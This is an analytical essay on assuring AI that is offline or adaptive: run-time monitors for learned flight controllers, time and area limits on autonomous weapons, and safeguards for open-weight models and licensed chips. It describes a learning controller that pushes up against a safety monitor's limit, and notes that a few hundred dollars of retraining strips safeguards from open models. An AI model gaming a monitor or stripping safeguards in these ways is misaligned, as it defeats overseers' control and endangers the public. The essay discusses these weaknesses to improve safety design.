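Conventional aircraft software starts from written requirements. Engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until they reach individual lines of code, so a reviewer can find out what any line is for. They then run tests and measure how much of the code the tests exercised.

A neural network does not fit this method even when it is frozen, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. The usual measure of test coverage is also uninformative. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so one test can produce 100% coverage.

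The regulators therefore want other kinds of evidence. EASA looks closely at how the developer chose the training data and how well the model performs on separate data that represent real operations. The FAA focuses more on measured properties of the finished model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. Both kinds of evidence describe one particular set of weights, so they would no longer apply if the model changed its weights during a flight. EASA's guidance calls for an analysis of what to reassess even when a frozen model is only moved to different hardware.

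Experience in service could not easily supply the missing evidence. For large airliners, the usual target is no more than one catastrophic failure of a given kind in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence from flight hours alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The count would restart whenever the model changed, at least if the change could affect the failure in question. Regulators therefore have to rely heavily on reasoning about the design, which requires the design to stay the same long enough for somebody to examine it.

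Freezing models slows their improvement. The FAA acknowledges that manufacturers can update less often because each update must be assured, and it wants assurance methods proportionate to the change. For low-risk functions, one such method might be to approve retraining in advance, as is done for medical devices. This seems much less suitable for flight controls, because the pass mark for a retrained model would have to rule out failures too rare to appear in any test.

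### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance avoids some of this difficulty because it does not require proof that the complex software is safe. The arrangement has four parts:

1. An untrusted controller, perhaps a neural network, flies the aircraft in normal conditions.
2. A monitor, simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods, continually measures how close the aircraft is to a danger.
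3. A backup controller, also verified, can perform one limited manoeuvre that makes the aircraft safe.
4. A switching rule gives control to the backup when the monitor detects that the aircraft has reached a set limit.

The limit has to leave enough room for the backup to work, so it comes from what the backup can do. Suppose, as a simplified example, that an aircraft is descending at speed *v*, that the backup takes a time *t* to respond, and that it can then slow the descent at a rate *a*. The lowest safe height for switching is

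*h* = *v*²/(2*a*) + *vt*

If the aircraft is descending at 30 m/s and can slow its descent at 10 m/s² after a delay of half a second, it falls 15 metres during the delay and another 45 while braking. The monitor must therefore act at 60 metres or higher. Doubling the descent speed to 60 m/s raises this minimum to 210 metres, three and a half times as high.

The result depends on the inputs. If the aircraft is heavily loaded and can manage only 8 m/s², it needs about 71 metres. A monitor that still switched at 60 metres would let it hit the ground at about 13 m/s. The formula also assumes a steady speed during the delay, but an untrusted controller might be steepening the dive then. If it were adding 5 m/s² of downward acceleration, the backup would need about 68 metres. A careful designer would assume the worst command the controller can give, the heaviest load and the largest altimeter error,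 and would set the limit well above 60 metres.

The FAA's roadmap treats run-time assurance as a subject for research and lists three questions about it. It asks whether the designers built the monitor's model of the aircraft correctly, how confident anyone can be that the backup will work, and why, if the backup guarantees safety, it isn't used all the time. The heavily loaded aircraft shows why the first two questions matter. The third has a fairly good answer in that example, because a backup that can only level off can't fly the aircraft to its destination. It is harder to answer for a system like the one on the X-15. Engineers fitted adaptive control to that aircraft to get good handling across an enormous range of speeds and heights, and any backup would have had to cope with the same range.

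This arrangement is attractive for adaptive systems because the safety evidence concerns the monitor and the backup, which stay fixed. In principle, the controller could keep learning without invalidating that evidence. The arrangement also does not need a radio link. The regulators have not endorsed continued learning on this basis. The FAA discusses the method for learned AI, and EASA is considering monitors as a possible kind of evidence. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, assessed run-time assurance among other ways to reduce risk and still recommended new standards and certification processes for AI.

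### The record of the F-16 system

The best-known system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, protects human pilots. The US Air Force began using it on F-16 fighters in 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot has almost no room left to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness in hard turns.

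These rescues are good evidence that a monitor, a backup and a switching rule can work together in real emergencies, at high speed and without anyone on the ground involved. A fighter diving at a hillside with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed without the system, so the rescues are more credible than most claims of prevented accidents. But a count of rescues leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent and the times it intervened unnecessarily.

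The F-16 example is weaker evidence about AI because the untrusted controller is a trained pilot, who wants to avoid the ground and rarely comes near the limit. A learning controller might come near it constantly. Suppose that a backup fails once in every 10,000 uses. If the controller triggers it once in 1,000 flight hours, the aircraft can expect one failed rescue in 10 million hours. If the controller later learns to save fuel by flying right up to the limit, and triggers the backup every hour, the expected interval falls to 10,000 hours. Failed rescues become a thousand times as frequent, even though the monitor and the backup have not changed. A designer could guard against this by having the aircraft count the interventions and restore the controller's original weights after, say, the third.

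### Dangers that nobody wrote down

Like any embedded constraint, a monitor needs a danger that is foreseen and measurable, and height above the ground is very easy to measure. But if an automated aircraft mistook a taxiway for the runway beside it and descended towards that flat surface at the right speed and angle, a ground-collision monitor would not detect the error, because it has to permit landings. Another monitor could compare the aircraft's position with a map of the runways, but somebody would have to anticipate the mistake and keep the map current.

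The X-15 crash is an older example of the same difficulty. A monitor that checked for oscillation would probably have acted too late, because the aircraft was already upside down in a supersonic dive when the oscillation began. One that tracked the heading could have acted while the drift was still slow, although that is easy to recommend after the crash.

Adding monitors helps, but they may conflict. For example, one monitor might trigger a climb because it detects rising ground ahead, while another blocks the climb because it detects an aircraft above. The designers then need a rule for choosing between them, which makes the combined system harder to verify than a single monitor.

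### The cost of needless interventions

A designer who is unsure of the limit can raise it, but a higher limit causes more needless interventions. In the example above, switching at 90 metres would protect even the heavily loaded aircraft, but it would also interrupt a pilot who meant to level off at 70. An unexpected climb can be dangerous if other aircraft are overhead. Crews may also switch off a system that annoys them. If a monitor intervened needlessly once in 1,000 flight hours, and a real emergency occurred once in 100,000, crews would experience a hundred needless interventions for every real emergency, and some would probably disable the system before they needed it.

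The F-16's designers gave the system three aims, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. This order makes sense when a competent pilot is usually in control. For an uncrewed aircraft with a learning controller, avoiding collisions could reasonably come before not impeding the controller, because interrupting a delivery does little harm. The limit could then be set much more cautiously, as long as the backup manoeuvre does not endanger anybody else.

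### Frozen models in a changing world

Airports, aircraft and weather keep changing after a model is frozen, and an airliner may fly for 25 years. The FAA expects developers to consider all the conditions a learned system will meet over its life. It leaves any conditions outside those to the monitoring programme that every certified aircraft already has.

How much this matters depends on the task. A network that stands in for a set of equations, as the Collins altitude adviser appears to, is fairly well protected because the correct answers change little. The FAA also expects applications that interpret camera images or perceive the aircraft's surroundings, and these are more exposed. If airports replaced their runway lights with ones that look different on camera, a landing aid trained on the old lights might perform worse at many airports within a few years. This would be covariate shift,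 and a run-time monitor that measured only height and speed would not detect it.

EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, suggests that regulators ask applicants how they will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment. Detecting these problems is easier in aviation than in most industries. Even an aircraft that sends no data in flight normally lands within a day, and its operator can then copy the recordings. If the problem is serious enough, a regulator can ground every aircraft of that type. Correcting the model will take longer, since the retrained version needs its own safety assurance. Until it passes, the operator can keep using the old model where it still works and tell crews not to rely on it at airports with the new lights.

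## Autonomous weapons: limits that work without a radio link

An attack drone may never come back, and the enemy will try to jam its radio link in flight. Any limit on what the weapon does after losing the link therefore has to be built into the weapon.

According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Most of these drones need a continuous link to an operator who flies them, finds the target and fires. When jamming, terrain or distance breaks the link, most crash or drift off course. This often spares bystanders, but armies want to prevent it. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot affect, though the cable limits their range. The alternative is to let the drone finish the attack by itself, so jamming pushes armies towards the weapons that are hardest to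 oversee. According to CSIS, automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine. Nobody has yet fielded a drone that can do everything alone, although Russia's V2U comes close.

### A precedent: mines that destroy themselves

Land mines raised the same problem long before AI. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it, even years after the war ends, and the army that laid it usually cannot switch it off. In 1996, states dealt with part of the problem in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular types of weapon.

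The strictest technical rule covers remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which aircraft or artillery scatter over an area. Each mine must have a timer that blows it up (self-destruction) and a part it cannot work without, typically its battery, that irreversibly runs out (self-deactivation). At most 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

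If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, but no more than 10 may still work after 120. The backup therefore has to disable at least 990 of the 1,000 mines whose timers failed, which is a reliability of 99%. In general, if *s* is the share of mines that fail to self-destruct and *b* is the share of those that the backup also fails to disable, the rule requires

*s* × *b* ≤ 0.001

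The more reliable the self-destruct timer is, the less reliable the backup has to be. If only 1% of the mines failed to self-destruct, the backup could fail in 10% of those cases. If 20% failed in the field, the backup could fail in only 0.5% of them.

A battery is a good backup for a timer because it deactivates the mine by running out, even if the timer fails. The rule still allows 1,000 mines to stay live in the ground for up to three more months. Deactivated mines still contain explosive, so clearance teams have to treat every one as live.

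### How self-destruct mechanisms performed in the field

The US scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, most of them set to explode within hours or days. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, compared their record with the Pentagon's claims. Those claims implied that about 1 mine in 10,000, or 12 in all, would fail to self-destruct. A contractor who cleared one of seven sectors in Kuwait found well over a thousand that had failed.

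This would be roughly 1% of all the mines, so it does not by itself show a failure rate above the treaty's 10% limit. That limit applies only to activated mines, and some of these may never have armed. But the failures were about a hundred times as common as the tests implied, and the count left out six sectors.

Israel's M85, a small bomblet released from artillery shells, has a self-destruct fuse, and about 1% or fewer failed in tests. King, Dullum and Østern's *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007) found a failure rate of about 10% in southern Lebanon, where Israel had used it in 2006. Bomblets that land among trees or on soft ground behave differently from those on a test range. Regulators should probably expect a similar gap between test and field performance for autonomous weapons, whose software depends even more on its surroundings than a fuse does.

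Many governments decided that self-destruct timers were not enough. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits all anti-personnel mines, including those with timers, and more than 150 states have joined it. The US, Russia and China never did, and five European neighbours of Russia left it in 2025 and 2026.

### US Directive 3000.09

The best-known national rules on autonomous weapons are in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under its definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after somebody has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

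The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not seem to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

The directive requires weapons to complete their attacks within the time and geographic area that the commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do this must break off or get further operator input before continuing. Under jamming it cannot get that input, so it must break off. The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), mentioned only the time. Neither version sets a number, whereas the mine rule gives 30 days and 10%. Under the directive, a commander could intend an attack to last ten minutes or ten hours.

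The 2023 text is looser on lost communications. The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if the link degraded or failed, they would not choose targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The current version omits this rule. A drone designed to choose its own targets when jammed would now presumably count as an autonomous weapon, because it can operate as one. It would then generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. In effect, case-by-case review has replaced a flat design rule, which is more flexible but leaves outsiders unable to tell what the Pentagon allows. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the process.

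Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack are exempt from the senior review if they target only equipment and an operator supervises them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover mines, so it would not apply even to one that used AI to select its targets.

### Testing after a change

The directive's rules on change would cover a retrained model, although it does not mention machine learning by name. After a weapon's first operational tests, the Pentagon's testing office directs the collection of data from it. Further changes undergo "appropriate" testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. The tests have to identify any new operating states, such as searching without a link. Each new state needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require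 retesting the whole system.

If the new algorithms differ so much that the weapon's earlier approval no longer covers it, the weapon must go through senior review again. Like the EU's rule on substantial modification, this gives developers a reason to seek broad approval at the start.

Before approving a weapon for use, the officials also have to verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a realistic form of oversight for a weapon that spends most of its life in a depot, though it can't correct a drone already in the air. If one crew reports an odd attack, engineers can correct the model and update the rest of the stock before launch.

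The 2026 memorandum calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor their operation and take corrective action. It also aims to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. The restriction is reasonable because an army could not rely on a weapon that a supplier might switch off. But the manufacturer often understands the software best, and the restriction prevents it from sending out a correction on its own initiative the way Waymo did.

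### What limits of time and area can achieve

In a hypothetical example, a drone loses its link over farmland and begins looking for military trucks by itself. It flies at 100 km/h and scans a strip half a kilometre wide, so it covers 25 square kilometres in half an hour. If there are two civilian trucks per square kilometre, it examines about 50 of them. If its software mistakes 1 civilian truck in 1,000 for a military one, and it meets no real target first, the chance that it attacks a civilian truck is about 5%. Limiting the search to ten minutes would reduce this to less than 2%. Over 1,000 such flights, the expected number of wrongful attacks would fall from about 49 to about 17.

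The time limit reduces the danger from mistakes even when nobody foresaw their cause. It is therefore more useful against unpredictable behaviour than most embedded constraints, including many of the run-time monitors in aircraft. However, it does not make an unreliable weapon safe. If the software's error rate rose to 1 in 10, the drone would still have an 83% chance of attacking a civilian truck within the ten minutes.

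Time is also easier to limit than area. A clock works under jamming, but jammers often block satellite navigation as well as the radio link, so a drone may be unable to detect that it has left its permitted zone. A short time limit partly makes up for this, because a drone flying at 100 km/h can get no more than about 17 km away in ten minutes.

When the time runs out, the drone needs a fallback state, perhaps disarming its warhead and landing. This fallback can fail, just as a mine's timer can. If 1% of 10,000 drones failed to disarm, 100 live warheads would be left on the ground. An international rule could set a maximum failure rate, as the mine protocol did, and require tests on realistic terrain.

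### The Red Cross position and the case for existing law

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants new binding rules on autonomous weapons. Its *ICRC Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) recommends banning unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and banning the use of autonomous weapons against people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which armies use them, together with human supervision and the ability to intervene in time.

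The ICRC starts from the duties of the commander who launches an attack. The commander must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Commanders cannot make these judgements about a weapon if they do not know what, when or where it will strike. This is an obvious concern with weapons that learn in use.

The proposal's use of "sufficiently" leaves much to interpretation, since all weapons are somewhat unpredictable and artillery shells regularly miss. Jamming also makes the demand for timely intervention hard to meet. An offline weapon could meet it only partly, by stopping itself, so the limits on time and area would have to provide most of the control.

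Russia contends that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and the US prefers voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). There is a serious argument for relying on existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever the technology. It also takes account of circumstances, so a weapon that searches for warships in the open ocean may be lawful even though the same software would be unlawful in a city. A general ban might prohibit both uses. Defenders of this view add that a precise autonomous weapon could harm fewer civilians than unguided shells.

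Some also point to legal weapons reviews. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The US has not joined that protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of each autonomous weapon and of modifications to it. However, each state reviews its own weapons and seldom publishes the results, and many states are not known to carry out regular reviews.

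The history of mines counts against relying on existing law alone. The ban on indiscriminate attacks already applied to mines before 1996, but states still found it useful to agree on the 30-day and 10% limits, because an engineer cannot work out from a general principle how reliable a timer must be. Those limits could supplement the general law without replacing it. The case for a complete ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to settle, because it depends on whether anyone can measure unpredictability well enough to define which weapons are banned.

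### Reviewing a weapon that learns after its review

A legal review assesses a weapon as it is at the time. If the weapon's software later changes how it selects targets, the review's conclusions may no longer hold. But armies cannot refuse all change, because the enemy adapts. For example, a model trained to recognise one kind of tank may fail once crews weld metal cages onto their tanks.

Suppose reviewers want 95% confidence that a drone mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian trucks for military ones. The drone's software would have to classify about 3,000 varied pictures of civilian trucks without a mistake. A computer at a base could run this test in minutes on every retrained version. The lawyers could approve the test, the pass mark and the permitted types of target in advance, much as the FDA approves a change control plan. They would need to review the weapon again only if a version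 failed or the army wanted to use it somewhere new.

None of this works for a drone that changes its own weights during a flight. Nobody can inspect the new version before it attacks, and learning may make the drone worse because it rarely gets feedback on whether a target was military. A burning military truck looks much like a burning civilian one, and a one-way attack drone destroys itself along with the target. An enemy could also use decoys to train the drone to ignore real tanks.

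States could therefore reasonably forbid weapons from changing how they select targets after launch, while letting their navigation and flight control adapt within tested limits. Militaries would probably lose little, since most of the benefit of learning comes from pooling data at the base and retraining there. They would lose more if drones began to fly for weeks at a time. Compliance would be hard to verify, because a drone with frozen weights looks the same from outside as one that learns. States would have to rely largely on one another's reviews, or inspect wreckage.

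### The treaty talks after November 2026

The CCW's members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums still have no agreed definition of them. At the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, a group of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour, although JURIST describes the figure as including states that were only open to negotiating one.

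The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a draft text was weakened over a week. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main parts were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

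The final decision gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. Countries will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ICRC's reading fits the text better, because Russia or the US can still block a binding result in 2028. The experts can still draft technical provisions, and a good draft on time limits and fallback states would be useful whether or not it becomes binding.

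Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that states serious about the issue will have to negotiate outside the CCW. Governments dissatisfied with Amended Protocol II did this successfully, negotiating the Mine Ban Treaty in about a year. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and those most likely to use autonomous weapons would probably stay out. The treaty might still discourage them from using such weapons by making the weapons less respectable, or by leading allies to refuse to host them.

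### The responsibility gap

If a weapon kills civilians in a way that nobody intended or foresaw, it may be unclear who deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that we can hold people responsible for a machine only as far as they can predict and control it, and that makers and operators are increasingly unable to do this with machines that learn.

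Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the premise that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, and considers three candidates. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the army that the weapon might choose the wrong targets, or if its behaviour came from experience they did not supply. Blaming the commander is unfair if the commander could not predict or control the weapon's choice. The machine cannot bear responsibility because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who act with some independence but are not fully responsible for what they do.

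The main reply is that the commander is responsible for the decision to launch. Someone who releases a weapon they know to be unpredictable is risking other people's lives, and can deserve blame for that even without foreseeing the particular death. Armed forces generally take this view. NATO's principles call for "clear human responsibility", as an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official places responsibility with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The official also claims that Directive 3000.09 keeps a human operator in the loop, but the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and defines autonomous weapons to include systems that attack without further human action.

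The reply is persuasive as a moral argument when the commander understood the risk, but less so when the army had assured the commander that the weapon was safe and its behaviour later changed. Responsibility might then move to the officials who approved the weapon, but if dozens of people each made a small, reasonable decision, none may deserve much blame.

Criminal law leaves a wider gap. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so a commander who was merely careless about a drone's error rate would probably escape conviction. Command responsibility punishes commanders for crimes they should have prevented, but it concerns crimes by human subordinates. The state remains responsible under international law for violations by its armed forces and can owe compensation, and the manufacturer may sometimes be liable in civil law. Neither form of liability meets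 Sparrow's demand that a person answer for the death.

Missing evidence is a more practical obstacle. A car's data recorder normally survives a crash, but a one-way attack drone destroys its records when it explodes, and it cannot send them beforehand if its radio is jammed. If the model's weights were frozen, the army could keep a copy and use it to reconstruct roughly what the drone would have done with a given view of the road. If the drone had been learning in flight, the version that carried out the attack would no longer exist, and investigators could not establish whether the fault lay in the original model, the learning or the commander's orders.

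## Open-weight models: safeguards in the model and in the chip

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or alter it on their own machines. After release, the developer can't correct those copies and doesn't know who most of the people holding them are. Any safeguard that has to work on those copies must already be in the weights, or in the chips that run them.

### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

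A company that keeps a model on its own servers handles every request, so it can log requests, filter answers, close the account of someone who seems to be planning a crime, and quickly replace the model. It can do none of this with a copy on someone else's computer. The company may publish a corrected version, but it cannot recall the old one or make anyone install the new one.

Releasing a model's weights is close to irreversible for faults that enable misuse, but less so for faults that cause accidental harm. Suppose 10,000 organisations run a model that sometimes gives wrong drug doses, and 95% of them switch to a corrected version within a month. Most of the danger is then gone, much as it is when people patch ordinary software. But if the fault is that the model will help write malicious software, the 500 organisations still using the old version probably include nearly everyone who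 wanted that help.

Users can also keep training the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) regard this freedom to modify models as the defining challenge for the safety of open models. An open-weight model can easily be both offline and adaptive, and the people who change it may have no contact with the people who tested it.

Publishing a model's weights also has benefits. Outsiders can study the model, and a hospital can use it without sending patient records to another company. A medical device manufacturer that downloads a model can keep the same version for as long as it likes, which avoids a supplier's unannounced updates. A careful user may well be safer with an open model than with one that its supplier updates.

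### How widely companies use open models

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on a seven-month investigation into Chinese open models. It concludes that American businesses increasingly use these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American ones (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

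*US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports figures that two companies gave the investigators. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the US. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Neither company had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or had paid one.

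Free downloads leave no sales records, so it is hard to tell from spending figures who uses a model. Nobody has a list of users like the list of owners that a car recall can start from. The chairmen add that a firm can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the chairmen's warning that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the report's foreword, however, the years and billions refer to replacing network equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, for which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme. For AI models, the chairmen write that replacing the derivatives can take months of work and that tracing them is far harder than finding a piece of equipment. DoorDash estimated six months for one model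 embedded in a larger system.

Replacing one known model may take months, while finding every copy in an economy could take years and would probably never be complete. The comparison with Huawei is limited because a model is easier to replace than equipment on a mast, but harder for an inspector to find.

The report's 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials, which is a list of the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. A bill of materials would be useful regardless of one's views on China, because a regulator could use it to warn firms that use a faulty model. It would not help against criminals, because they would not file one. The chairmen also want the US to build its own open models, which might be more trustworthy than Chinese ones but would be just as hard to recall.

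The chairmen's strongest evidence on misuse concerns an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself at about the level of Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Keeping Mythos Preview private had therefore delayed public access to this level of capability by about five months. NIST, the US standards agency, called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to remove its safeguards.

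### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

Developers usually add safeguards by training a finished model to refuse dangerous requests. The dangerous knowledge remains in the weights, and further training can make it accessible again. The earlier safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues reviewed consistently failed within several hundred steps of retraining, where each step is a small adjustment to the weights. They proposed preventing the model from acquiring the knowledge at all.

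Researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on all the text. For the others, software searched the training documents for terms connected with biological threats and flagged any document that contained at least two. The strict version of the filter deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the final phase to a small AI classifier, which restored those it judged harmless, so that phase lost only about 5% of its documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

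To measure the effect, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. The questions have four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which a model judges each answer without seeing the others.

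On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense, and school and college biology did not appear to drop. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on related scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best existing safeguards withstood.

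In a second experiment, which matters more for ordinary users, the researchers retrained the models on harmless text from Wikipedia, as a firm might retrain one on its own files. This quickly disabled the safeguards that other models had acquired at the end of training, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of threats. So a company that adapts an open model for customer service may remove its safeguards by accident, and would have no reason to notice.

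### How much weight the result can bear

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. The researchers argue that a person who can find the right passage may not gain much from the model. That is fair for a single fact but less so for a long project, where the difficulty lies in combining many papers. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, helped with this weakness, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried.

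The claim that filtering does not reduce a model's harmless knowledge also needs qualifying. The researchers left virology and medical genomics out of their tests of such knowledge because these subjects overlap heavily with the filtered material. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it left unmeasured any loss to vaccine researchers, who would be the first to notice it. A developer that keeps its model private could give trusted scientists the missing material separately. With an open model, anything supplied to the scientists' copies would be available to everyone else.

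The attacks also used little compute. The longest took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost around $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. The few thousand dollars that the House chairmen mention would buy perhaps thirty times as much computing time. Zhipu's model is presumably much larger, so the comparison is loose, but resisting a $100 attack is weak evidence that a model would resist one with thirty times the budget. Attack methods will also improve, and a copy released today will have to withstand the methods of 2030 with the weights it has now.

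Filtering training data probably works best when the danger comes from particular facts. It is much less promising for hacking, because a model that is good at finding and fixing software bugs is also good at finding bugs to exploit. A filter strict enough to prevent this would have to remove much of the programming material. The developer can hardly build such a safeguard into the weights, and must therefore decide whether to publish them.

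One useful way to decide whether to release an open-weight model is to test it after an attack instead of before. When OpenAI prepared its open gpt-oss models in 2025, it retrained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. Regulators could require such a test, with a generous margin to allow for better attack methods later. The test is useful even if somebody later removes the model's safeguards. It would have to come before release, because refusing permission afterward has no effect, and a government can only require it of developers within its jurisdiction.

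### A chip that needs permission to continue

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Some researchers therefore want chips to require an offline licence, which permits a certain number of operations. After that, the chip stops or runs very slowly until its owner obtains another licence.

During manufacture, the chip receives a unique identity and a public key for checking digital signatures. A licensing authority, which could be the manufacturer or a government agency, writes a licence that specifies one chip, an allowance of operations and a serial number. The authority signs the licence with a private key that only it holds. The owner can then load the licence from a memory stick, without a network. The chip checks the signature, identity and serial number, so it rejects a licence that is forged, copied from another chip or already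 used. A counter on the chip subtracts each operation from the allowance until none is left.

For example, suppose the allowance is 2.6 × 10²¹ operations and the chip performs 10¹⁵ a second. The licence lasts

2.6 × 10²¹ / 10¹⁵ = 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 30 days.

This assumes the chip always runs at full speed. If it were busy 40% of the time, the licence would last 75 days, and an unused chip in a warehouse would never use it up. The licence is based on computation because an offline chip can count its own work. An expiry date would be simpler, but the chip has no trustworthy source for the date.

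The scheme's main attraction is that a chip stops working unless the authority renews its licence. If smugglers take a chip abroad, the authority can withhold the next licence without having to find the chip or send it a signal. A self-deactivating mine works on the same principle, since it stops working when its battery runs down. The delay before a chip stops can still be significant. If 1,000 chips vanished at random points in their licences, they would have about half their allowances left, or 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in total.

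An offline licence limits how much computing a chip can do, but not what the computing is for. The 17-hour attack on the filtered models would have used at most 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 5% of one chip's monthly allowance. An authority that counted operations could therefore notice somebody training a large new model, which might need thousands of licences, but not somebody removing the safeguards from an existing one. Licences would also not affect small models that run on a laptop, unless governments extended them to laptops.

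### Objections to licensed chips

The owner of a chip has physical access to it and may have a good laboratory and several years in which to defeat the counter. A successful attack might not be a disaster if it took weeks of skilled work on each chip, because a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to repeat that work on every one. A flaw in the chip's software would be worse, since one program might then unlock all the chips. Theft of the private key would be worse still, because the thief could issue valid licences to anyone.

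The opposite danger is that legitimate users lose the use of their chips. If the authority went bankrupt, suffered a cyberattack or fell out with a foreign government, computers in hospitals and banks could stop working within a month or so. Buyers abroad might reasonably prefer a less powerful chip without this dependence. The authority could issue spare licences in advance, but any design that makes supply more reliable also makes control slower, because a country with a year of spare licences has little reason to fear losing the next one.

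The privacy objection is weaker for offline licences than for most alternatives, because the authority learns only that a certain chip needs another allowance, not what work it has done. But licensing that does not inspect the work cannot detect a small, dangerous retraining run. If governments want the chip to distinguish dangerous work from harmless work, something would have to inspect the work, and privacy would become a serious concern.

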